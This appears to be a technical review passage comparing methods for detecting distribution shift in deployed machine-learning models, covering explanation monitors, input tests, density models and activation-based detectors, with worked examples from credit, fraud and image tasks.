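Explanations don't reveal shifts in features the model ignores, which is useful only if the model is right to ignore them. Taly and Sato give an example where the model is wrong to ignore a feature. The correct answer is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. In the training data x₂ is always 0, so the correct answer always equals x₁, and the model learns to output x₁.

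After deployment, x₂ is always 1. The correct answer is now the opposite of x₁, and the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. But x₁ has the same distribution as before, and x₂ still has an attribution of zero, so the explanations and predictions haven't changed.

An explanation monitor cannot distinguish this from the harmless change in X₃ above. Only an input monitor can detect it, and that monitor would raise an alarm in both cases. A feature that barely varied in training therefore needs its own input check, since the model had no chance to learn whether it matters.

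Taly and Sato also give the reverse case. If every new case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model is still always right, although x₁ has shifted greatly. Whether Google's comparison would detect the shift depends on the baseline. With the training average of 0.5 as the baseline, the attribution of x₁ changes from an even mix of −0.5 and +0.5 to always +0.5, but its average absolute value stays at 0.5. With a baseline of 0, that average doubles from 0.5 to 1.

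### Concept shift

The rule that links inputs to outcomes stayed the same in the XOR example, but it is the only thing that changes in a pure concept shift, such as the earlier rise in interest rates. All three distances are then zero, and neither more data nor a different attribution method can make them nonzero.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the same limit, that a concept shift is detectable without labels only if the inputs also change. Even then, the change in the inputs triggers the alarm, and the size of that change does not show how much the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

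This matters because concept shifts appear to be common in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the outcome given the inputs were the most prevalent kind. According to slides about the work on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, such changes were the main cause of the loss in 80% of the 169 pairs of old and new populations with a significant loss of performance. These pairs are not a random sample of deployed models, so the share could be quite different for a bank's models.

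*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the pattern to missing variables and hidden confounders. A loan form might not ask whether the applicant's partner has a job. If more partners become unemployed, the same answers on the form will mean a higher risk. Images are different because people label them fairly consistently. Mougan and colleagues write in the earlier version that what a dog looks like stays the same across datasets, whereas the pandemic changed how people shop.

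### Estimating accuracy without labels

Concept shift is the extreme case of a more general problem. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered an operator who has perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs, but has no new outcomes. They proved that this operator can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible relation between the new inputs and outcomes. So no method of estimating accuracy without new outcomes works for every kind of shift.

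Their own example uses normal distributions, but a simple loan model shows the same thing. Last year, 200 of 1,000 applicants had high debt, and 120 of them defaulted. Of the other 800, 80 defaulted. The model predicts default for everyone with high debt and for nobody else, so it was wrong about 160 people, or 16%. This year, 300 of 1,000 applicants have high debt. There are at least two ways to read that:

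| Assumption | Defaults | Defaults the model misses | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each debt level carries the same risk as before (*covariate shift*) | 250 | 70 | 19% |
| Defaulters and repayers each have the same mix of debt as before, but there are more defaulters (*label shift*) | 400 | 160 | 22% |

The forms, attributions and scores are identical under both assumptions, so they can't show which is right. But one assumption implies more than twice as many missed defaults as the other.

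Methods that estimate accuracy can still work well when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's known accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the accuracy estimate. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On the XOR example, its estimate would still be 100%, because the model's outputs have not changed.

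Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what a wrong assumption costs. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. They simulated a real fall in listening, and also a failed database join that recorded zero activity for a random half of users. Then they tried two ways to estimate the model's F1-score, which combines how many of the flagged users really leave with how many of the leavers the model flags. *Importance weighting* assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. *Optimal transport* assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not, and pairs each new case with an old one. The table gives the average error of each estimate, next to the error from simply assuming that the score has not changed:

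| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate when its assumption holds and otherwise worse than doing nothing. In all three situations, an explanation monitor would have reported a change in the attribution of listening activity, but it would not have shown which situation had occurred. Leest and colleagues get that information from outside the model, by recording which joins and updates in the data pipeline have failed.

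Another approach is to predict only whether the model has got worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, sample alternative versions of the model that should fit the training data about equally well, and raise an alarm if these disagree with the deployed model unusually often on new cases. In principle this can catch the XOR failure, because the rule "x₁ XOR x₂" fits the training data perfectly and disagrees with the model on every new case. But their proof that links disagreement to lower accuracy assumes that the true rule for the outcomes has not changed. If the same applicants simply default more often, the alternative models disagree with the deployed model no more than before, and the monitor raises no alarm.

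The remaining option is to get some labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true outcomes with a larger number of unlabelled cases. Its experiments use one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The bank has to wait two years for a loan's final outcome, but it could record missed payments in the first few months, which would give it some earlier evidence about a concept shift.

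## How well do explanation monitors detect shifts in experiments?

Most of the favourable evidence comes from Mougan and colleagues, who devised the Explanation Shift Detector. They compared it with seven other monitors on synthetic and census data.

In the synthetic experiment, the outcome is x₁ · x₂ + x₃ and the features are normal with mean 0. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model on data where x₁ and x₂ are independent, then generated new data in which the two are more and more strongly correlated. A good monitor's score should rise with that correlation. The table shows how closely each score followed it, where 1 means a perfectly straight line. (The Wasserstein distance is how far the old predictions would have to move, on average, to match the new ones.)

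| Monitor | Correlation with the size of the shift |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier on attributions (Explanation Shift Detector) | 0.99 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 |
| NDCG of the feature ranking | 0.52 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 |

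The bottom row is expected, because that test checks one column at a time and no single column changes. The 0.18 is more surprising, because a classifier uses all the columns together, and an ideal classifier on the inputs can't do worse than one on the attributions.

The likely reason is the choice of classifier. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression on the attributions and don't state what they used on the inputs. If they used logistic regression there too, it could not have detected the shift, since the average of every input stays at 0. A flexible classifier would have found the correlation, and another table in the same paper lists the input classifier as detecting this kind of shift. Attributions make the task easy for logistic regression because the attributions for x₁ and x₂ are each about half of x₁ · x₂, and the average of that product rises with the correlation. Adding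 a column for x₁ · x₂ to the inputs would have helped just as much, so the 0.18 is weak evidence against monitoring inputs.

Attributions detect the shift slightly better than predictions because they let the detector exclude x₃, which hasn't changed and only adds noise to the prediction. At a correlation of 0.2, the average of x₁ · x₂ has risen by 0.2 standard deviations, but the average prediction has risen by only 0.14 of its own, larger standard deviation. Detecting the smaller rise equally reliably takes about twice as many cases.

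### What the correlations leave out

A monitor's score can closely track the size of a shift and still be a poor alarm. Suppose we test a monitor at correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and its AUC rises in equal steps from 0.500 to 0.505. It gets a perfect 1 on this measure, although no operator would notice the rise. Another monitor, which reads 0 when nothing has changed and 1 as soon as anything has, gets only 0.65 despite being a perfect alarm.

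An operator would rather know how often each monitor catches a shift of a given size when all of them raise false alarms equally often. Other work on shift detection measures this, or at least controls the false alarm rate. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* simulates data with 100 features and includes a condition with no drift. It adjusts the classifier's threshold to make false positive rates comparable, then tests changes in means, variances and covariances. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which looks for subgroups where a model has got worse, runs its tests at a fixed 5% significance level in simulations where the correct answer is known.

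For their simplest synthetic examples, Mougan and colleagues use a fixed threshold, which Mougan Navarro gives as a p-value of 0.05 with 50,000 cases on each side. They report one verdict per comparison, but not how often that verdict would be right over many repetitions or with fewer cases.

### A group the model has never seen

In the next experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on white people only, then mixed in growing proportions of people from another group. Race was not one of the model's features. When the new group was Black people, the Explanation Shift Detector's score had a correlation of 0.98 with the group's share of the data, compared with 0.99 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the inputs. Both figures have a margin of 0.01, so there is no real difference between them. Mougan and colleagues nevertheless claim in their discussion that explanation shift did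 better than the best baselines.

| Monitor | Logistic regression model | Boosted-tree model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| NDCG of the feature ranking | 0.37 | 0.81 |

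High scores are easy to get in this test. If a fifth of the new data comes from the new group and the rest from the old population, every gap between the old and new distributions is a fifth of what it would be with the new group alone. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distances therefore grow linearly with the new group's share, and so does the AUC of a classifier whose ranking of cases stays the same. The difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.99 is mostly sampling noise.

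NDCG doesn't have this property because it uses only the order of the features. In tests on four census tasks, it stopped responding once the new group made up somewhere between 20% and 40% of the data.

The Explanation Shift Detector was at or near the top in both experiments, while the simple input test came first in one and last in the other. Together, the experiments make a better case for the detector than either does alone. But the Wasserstein distance between predictions was close behind the detector both times, and it doesn't require attributions.

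How well the detector works also depends heavily on its set-up. The AUCs mentioned earlier for this kind of shift, from 0.52 to 0.63, span a large practical difference. With 1,000 test cases from each period, two identical distributions give an AUC above 0.521 about one time in twenty. If the operator sets the threshold there, a set-up with a true AUC of 0.52 catches the shift slightly less than half the time, while one with 0.63 catches it practically every time. For the boosted-tree model, replacing logistic regression with a decision tree as the detector lowered the AUC from 0.605 to 0.546. When the monitored model was itself a decision tree with only one or two levels of splits, the detector found almost nothing.

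### From California to Puerto Rico

The most realistic experiment uses a naturally occurring shift. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on 2014 data from California to predict who earns more than $50,000. They compared the model's attributions for California in 2014 with its attributions for California and six other states and territories in 2018. The 2018 attributions for California, where only the year had changed, were closest to the 2014 ones, and those for Puerto Rico were farthest.

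Place of birth was the main cause of the alarm for Puerto Rico. On the researchers' measure of how much the detector relies on a feature, it had a value of 0.81, compared with 0.31 for the next feature, occupation. Its value was even higher for Kansas (1.1), so it is less specific to Puerto Rico than it first appears. The result makes sense, but a chart of place of birth alone would have shown the difference, because few Californians were born in Puerto Rico. The researchers ran no other monitor in this experiment. They also don't report how accurate the model was in each place, so readers can't tell whether the alarm was useful.

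The results depend on the model. For a model that predicts employment, citizenship was the main cause of the shift in Puerto Rico. For one that predicts commutes longer than 20 minutes, Kansas had the highest AUC. An input monitor that compares the same columns gives the same result for every model. Some of the difference here arises because the tasks don't use exactly the same features, but this is the paper's clearest example of information that an input monitor wouldn't provide.

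### Models that get worse while the top features stay the same

Zafar and colleagues made models perform worse on purpose and checked whether the explanations changed. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, then damaged the test data in two ways. "Gaussian" noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature. "Uniform" noise multiplies each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifts it up or down, with a strength chosen to lower the model's performance. They also tested one natural shift by training on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and testing on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

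They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and checked whether the top three, five and ten were the same before and after. These are some of the results for the top five, with AUC as a percentage:

| Data and noise | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Features still in the top five | Features in the same place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, Gaussian | Random forest | 94.7 | 84.6 | 5 | 5 |
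| Synthetic, Gaussian | Boosted trees | 96.0 | 84.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Spending survey, uniform | Boosted trees | 85.4 | 79.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Communities and crime, uniform | Boosted trees | 89.4 | 81.4 | 4 | 1 |
| COMPAS, uniform | Random forest | 70.8 | 70.7 | 5 | 3 |
| German Credit, Gaussian | Random forest | 75.7 | 75.7 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the random forest lost ten points of AUC, but its five most important features stayed in the same order. Zafar and colleagues conclude that operators can't rely on SHAP rankings alone.

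That conclusion is right, but their full results are less one-sided than this row. The AUC fell by at least three points in eight of the 22 conditions they tested, and the top five or their order changed in six of those eight. They also changed in seven of the other 14. So the ranking was a weak signal of trouble, not a useless one. (The table also has errors, such as a case where 33% of five features kept their places, which is impossible.)

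In these experiments, a shift in the data that leaves the SHAP values unchanged counts as a miss, even if the model performs as well as before. Adding Gaussian noise to the spending survey changed the random forest's AUC from 87.00 to 86.99 and left its top five features and their average SHAP values the same. An operator who cares only about harmful shifts would not want an alert in this case.

### The COMPAS case

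The study's most serious claim comes from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. Zafar and colleagues damaged the age and race columns and measured the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders that the model flagged. It rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group. Yet the SHAP explanations looked stable, and age was not among the top five features before or after the damage. The researchers call this a "fairness blind spot".

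The harm affected both groups. The gap between them widened from 28 to 34 percentage points, although the privileged group's rate grew more in relative terms.

However, a simple chart of the predictions would have revealed the change. If half of the protected group did not reoffend, the extra false positives amount to 16% of the group. But the model's accuracy in the group fell only from 63.9% to 59.8%, so total errors rose by only about 4% of the group. The model must therefore also have missed fewer of the people who did reoffend, by about 12% of the group. Altogether, it would have flagged about 28 percentage points more of the group than before.

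This also means the SHAP values can't have been stable, because their joint distribution always shifts at least as much as the predictions do. The list of the top five features doesn't show that shift. A classifier trained on all the SHAP values would have had a large shift to detect, but Zafar and colleagues did not try one. Their results count against monitors that compare rankings, but provide little evidence about monitors that compare whole distributions.

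### An alarm that always rang

FMMO, the framework that Zafar and colleagues propose, adds two signals to their two ranking measures. One triggers an alert if a classifier can tell the new inputs from the old ones, and the other if the model's estimated performance drops. In each of the 22 conditions, at least one of the four signals triggered an alert.

The study did not test whether FMMO raises false alarms on unshifted data, so an alarm that is always on would have matched that record. One of the 22 alerts was for the German Credit forest (last row of the table), whose AUC did not fall. The researchers acknowledge that their design risks false positives and that more negative tests would help.

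The same gap affects the researchers' main recommendation, to add a *surrogate*, a single decision tree that imitates the model. The surrogate's top features changed far more often than the SHAP rankings did. But the researchers trained a new tree on the damaged data each time, and small changes in a sample can produce a very different tree. In one German Credit test, with a test set of only 300 people, none of the surrogate's top five features kept its place, while the boosted-tree model's AUC fell by less than one point. Training two surrogates on two random halves of undamaged data would have shown how much of this change was due to chance.

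### Fraud detection over time

Artificial noise only roughly imitates real change, but there is a similar result on natural data. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on the first 60% of a large set of card transactions and ran it unchanged on four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. The detector was an isolation forest, which looks for transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

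Between the first and last of these periods, the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. (This measure combines how many frauds the detector finds with how many of its alerts are correct.) The explanations hardly moved:

| | First period | Last period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of total attribution held by the top five features | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Effective number of features, out of 376 | 206 | 222 |

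The rank correlation between attributions in neighbouring periods was also fairly high, at 0.81 to 0.83. Ozechi does not report the correlation between two samples from the same period, which is needed to judge whether 0.81 indicates stability.

Part of the fall in performance comes from the fraud rate dropping from 4.3% to 3.8%, because even a detector that guesses at random scores lower on this measure when there is less fraud. But that drop is too small to explain the full 46% fall. Ozechi attributes the decline to input shift and found no statistical evidence of a concept shift.

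The attributions came from ExIFFI, a method specific to isolation forests. Ozechi rescaled them to add up to one, which hides any change that all features share. The top five features also could not be very informative, because the credit was spread over more than 200. This is another case in which summaries failed, but it covers only one dataset and one detector. Neither Ozechi nor Zafar and colleagues ran the Explanation Shift Detector, so these studies don't replicate or refute its results.

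### Explaining a loss of accuracy

Some researchers skip the alarm and try to work out which features are responsible for a loss of performance. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, point out that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals such a loss. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), attributes the loss directly:

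1. Use optimal transport to pair each new case with an old one.
2. Assume that the new case has the same outcome as its partner.
3. Put some features back to the partner's values and see how the model's error changes.
4. Average over all combinations of features with the Shapley formula.

In the notation used earlier for Shapley values, the function v becomes

v(K) = loss( f(x with features K as they are now and the rest as they were), ŷ )

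where ŷ is the outcome borrowed from the old case. An ordinary Shapley value measures what happens when the software reveals a feature. This one measures what happens when the feature shifts.

The accuracy of the loss estimate depends on the second step. If the pairing is correct and each case's outcome probabilities are within ε of its partner's, the estimated loss is off by at most 2ε (for a loss between 0 and 1). A dirty camera lens meets the condition on outcome probabilities, because a smudge doesn't change what is being photographed. A recession probably doesn't meet it, since it changes who defaults as well as what people write on the form.

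Decker and colleagues tested XPE on four image datasets with eight kinds of damage, such as fog, spatter and changes in brightness. They restored parts of each image and checked whether the parts with high attributions were the ones that reduced the error when restored. For comparison, they subtracted the ordinary Shapley values of each old image from those of the new image paired with it, which is close to what an attribution monitor does. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between these differences and the true change in error was never above 0.12. For XPE it was between 0.25 and 0.82. On the fourth dataset, handwritten digits, the correlation for the differences was slightly higher but never above 0.32.

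The comparison is a little unfair to attribution differences. The researchers took absolute values, so a feature whose shift helped the model looks the same as one whose shift hurt it. The test also measures whether a method can locate the harm in a single image, which an alarm doesn't have to do. Still, correlations this close to zero suggest that the feature whose attribution changed most is often not the one that caused the errors.

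A second test gave a similar result. Decker and colleagues trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only male voices, then tested it on data with a growing share of female voices. XPE attributed more and more of the estimated drop in performance to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices. Attribution differences did not respond to the change.

### Explaining a change in predictions

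A bank may also want to know why its average risk score has risen, whether or not the scores are still accurate. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains the rise by dividing it among subgroups of applicants. The method uses the structure of a decision tree, in which the average prediction depends only on the share of cases that goes each way at each split.

Take the two-feature model from the start, which predicts a 5% risk for neither problem, 15% for high debt, 25% for job loss and 55% for both. Last year half of the applicants had high debt, and one in five had lost a job whatever their debt. The average risk was 16%. This year 60% have high debt, and job losses among them have doubled to 40%, while nothing has changed for the other applicants. The average is now 22.2%. To divide the rise of 6.2 points, make the two changes one at a time, in both orders:

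| Order of changes | Due to more people with high debt | Due to more job losses among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt, then jobs | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Jobs, then debt | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.4 |

Most of the rise therefore comes from job losses among applicants who were already in debt. This is more specific than learning that the attributions for debt and job loss have both shifted.

For a model made of many trees, the method tries each tree and keeps the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it trains a surrogate tree. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between states and years in US census data. For every type of model, it left less than 6% of the change in the mean prediction unexplained on average.

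They also checked the attributions by reweighting the data to imitate one change at a time and measuring the effect on the average prediction. For neural networks, the median correlation between attribution and effect was 0.998, compared with 0.875 and 0.755 for two methods based on optimal transport. The researchers had to adapt both methods from other purposes and test them with a different kind of intervention, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

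The method explains only the average prediction, so it misses changes that cancel out. In the earlier example where two features swap ranges, the average stays the same, so the bank would have no reason to run the method, but an explanation monitor would raise an alarm. The bank also can't use the method to check whether 22.2% is correct. The higher scores may be accurate if job losses really have doubled among indebted applicants, but they are not if a new question on the form has led more people to tick the wrong box.

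## How do they compare with monitors of inputs and of internal activations?

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with monitors of inputs and predictions, but not with a monitor of *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Their models were mostly decision trees and linear models, which have no activations. Activation monitors come from work on image classifiers, so most of the evidence about them involves images.

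### Tests on the inputs

An input monitor needs only the data. The bank can run the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column of its application form, or a classifier two-sample test on whole forms. But, as before, these tests also detect shifts in columns the model ignores.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected four kinds of drift into a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. In an extreme case of false alarms, the column-by-column test raised an alert every time, with or without drift, because a few columns behave like identifiers and the researchers sampled the old and new data differently. The bank would have a similar problem with application numbers. Every number from this year is higher than every number from last year, so the gap between the two distributions is 1, the largest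 possible, even if the applicants are the same kind of people. The simple remedy, as with other unused columns, is to leave application numbers out of the input monitor.

A test on all columns together did much better. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares how similar cases are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 · average κ(old, new)

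Here κ is a similarity score, close to 1 for two nearly identical cases and close to 0 for two very different ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is about 0. To get a p-value, the software shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a value at least as large as the real one.

Comparing every pair of cases takes too long on large tables, so Pullu and colleagues used an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. It took a few seconds per window on a computing cluster. It caught 80.4% of the windows with strong drift and raised false alarms on 3.2% of those without. The test was unreliable when the drift affected fewer than 0.6% of rows. These figures somewhat overstate how well input monitoring performs, because the tests also used an artificial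 outcome column the researchers had built for the benchmark. In some of the simulations the inputs did not change, so a monitor of the inputs alone would have had no change to detect.

### Density models

The tests above need a window of cases, but a *density model* works on a single case. It learns the distribution of the training data and scores how likely each new input is under it. An obvious use is to reject inputs with low scores.

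Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used it to score SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

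The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of density model. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs than to house numbers.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a form has 100 independent, normally distributed answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared answers. For a typical applicant that sum is about 100, so the log density is about 50 below its maximum, which occurs when every answer is exactly average. A form with all average answers therefore has a density about e⁵⁰ times as high, yet practically no real applicant fills in such a form. Data that vary less than the training data can score higher for the same reason. Nalisnick and colleagues explain part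 of their result in terms of the variances of the two datasets. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes accepting an input only if it has a high density and also lies in a region that contains a non-negligible share of the probability.

*Resultant* (2024) reviews other explanations, including the complexity of the images and the architecture of the models, and concludes that the fundamental reasons are still unresolved. The most common fix is to divide the density by the density under a second model that represents foreign data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) points out that nobody knows the distribution of the foreign data, so researchers have to use a stand-in. The choice of stand-in matters a great deal. In a test in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative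 Models* (2021), one version of the fix separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.947. When the house numbers were 1.8 times as bright, the AUC was 0.312, which is worse than guessing.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a better density model would not solve the problem. In their example, familiar data are normal with mean 0 and foreign data are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density model that fits the familiar data perfectly peaks at 0 and detects foreign cases with an AUC of about 0.86. A model that peaks far below 0 fits the familiar data very badly, but it ranks higher values as more foreign, which gives the best possible AUC of 0.92. The perfect model does worse because its density contains no information about where the foreign data are, so it rates −2 as just as foreign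 as +2, although foreign data are almost never that low.

Other results fit this argument. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models mostly detect foreign images better than fully trained ones, although Nalisnick and colleagues had found that stopping training early did not prevent the problem in their experiment. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order by adding more noise to inputs that are less similar to a stored set of familiar ones. The method works even when the density model receives only meaningless noise, which suggests that its success comes mostly from the comparison with the stored set.

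The failure is less serious for an operator who monitors windows of inputs. A rule that rejects low scores accepted the house numbers, but their scores were clearly different from those of the familiar photographs, so a two-sample test on the scores, which detects a change in either direction, would have raised an alarm.

### From activations to an alarm

An activation monitor starts from what the network has already computed. The usual choice is the last layer before the output, where a large image classifier might have 1,024 activations per image. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the standard method:

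1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations, φ(x).
2. For each class c, average them to get a mean vector, μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix, Σ, for all classes, from the deviations around each image's own class mean.
4. For a new image, compute its distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.
5. Raise an alarm if that distance is above a threshold, typically one that 95% of familiar images stay below.

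The distance in step 4 is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

(Strictly, this is the squared distance, but the ranking is the same.) It measures how unusual a deviation is, given how the activations normally vary together. Take a layer with only two activations and a single class, where both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One input gives activations of 1.5 and 1.5, and another gives 1.5 and −1.5. Each of these values is quite ordinary on its own, and the two points are equally far from the mean in a straight line. For two activations, the formula becomes

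d = (a² + b² − 2 · 0.8 · ab) / (1 − 0.8²)

which gives (4.5 − 3.6) / 0.36 = 2.5 for the first input and (4.5 + 3.6) / 0.36 = 22.5 for the second. If the activations are normally distributed, 95% of familiar inputs are below 6. The first input passes, while the second raises an alarm because the two activations usually rise and fall together.

The method assumes normality, but Müller and Hein found that in many networks the lengths of the activation vectors vary far more than a normal distribution allows. The method then treats images that produce short vectors as familiar, whatever they show. This can happen even with a picture in a single colour, which a person would immediately recognise as foreign. For one network, the method failed on 10 of 17 such simple test sets. Dividing each activation vector by its length before step 2 reduced the number of failures to zero.

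They measured the overall effect on 44 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual score is FPR95, the share of foreign images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. The "false positives" in this score are missed detections, and the false alarm rate is fixed at 5%. Dividing by the length lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, so the improved method still misses about a third of the foreign images.

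Methods that use only these activations cannot detect some of that remainder. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, because the network had never had to tell cats from dogs and so had not learned to represent the difference. Explanation monitors similarly miss changes in features the model ignores.

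A second problem is that the useful directions in activation space depend on the shift. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular set of foreign images, the AUC rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others. A detector trained on each new window, such as the classifier two-sample test, can learn the relevant directions from that window. The Mahalanobis distance can't, because it must be fitted before any foreign data arrive.

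### Single images or whole windows

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the best-known early benchmark of tests on windows. They simulated about ten kinds of shift in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shifts included noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the methods detected:

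| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test each pixel separately | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Train a classifier on the images | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Compress with an untrained network, then MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Test each output probability separately | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The last method performed best overall. It is a prediction monitor because it uses the image classifier's ten class probabilities. Mougan and colleagues cite the benchmark as an example of testing a network's latent space, but the benchmark's main result is not evidence for testing a classifier's hidden activations.

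Running fewer tests helps, as in the earlier example of a form with 100 columns. There are only ten output probabilities to test, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark in 2026, and their detection rates were within 0.03 to 0.05 of the originals on average.

The classifier on the images needed more data, but it could also help show what had changed. When the tests detected a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, Rabanser and colleagues looked at the images that the classifier rated most typical of the test set. Many were sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which is a real but harmless difference.

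Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested monitors of activations on both single images and windows of images. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to another, where one network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. For single images, the Mahalanobis distance was the best of the six methods shown for that network, with an AUC of 0.773, but at the usual threshold it missed 85% of the images from the second collection. Two-sample tests on the same network's activations detected the shift far more reliably, using windows of 16 to 64 images. One test had a consistently high detection rate with 16 images, while others needed larger windows.

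Simple averaging would produce much of this advantage. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUC of 0.773 means that foreign images score about one standard deviation higher on average, which is too small a difference to judge a single image. But the average score of 16 images varies only a quarter as much, so the same difference is about four of its standard deviations.

Waiting for the window to fill delays detection. Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their measurements because it depends on the application. They also calculated their detection rate only from windows that contain shifted images, so it does not measure how often the same tests would raise an alarm on windows without them.

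For single images, no method is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four image collections. With an older type of network trained from scratch, scores based on the outputs did best when the foreign images resembled the training images, and scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the difference grew. With a *vision transformer*, a newer type of network, the best scores were mainly those that measure how much of an activation vector is lost when it is compressed. The improved Mahalanobis distance was rarely among the best scores on these fairly small collections, but on ImageNet it ranked first in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score. An operator therefore has to test an activation monitor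 on the network in question before choosing it, because published rankings may not apply to that network.

### Detectors based on gradients and attributions

Two detectors for images lie between activation monitors and explanation monitors. They use *gradients*, which measure how much one quantity in a network would change if another changed slightly.

The first is GradNorm, from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It measures how far a prediction is from giving every class the same probability, then computes how strongly this depends on the weights of the last layer. Familiar images should have larger gradients. For the last layer, the score reduces to a product:

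score = (sum of |hᵢ|) × (sum of |p_c − 1/C|)

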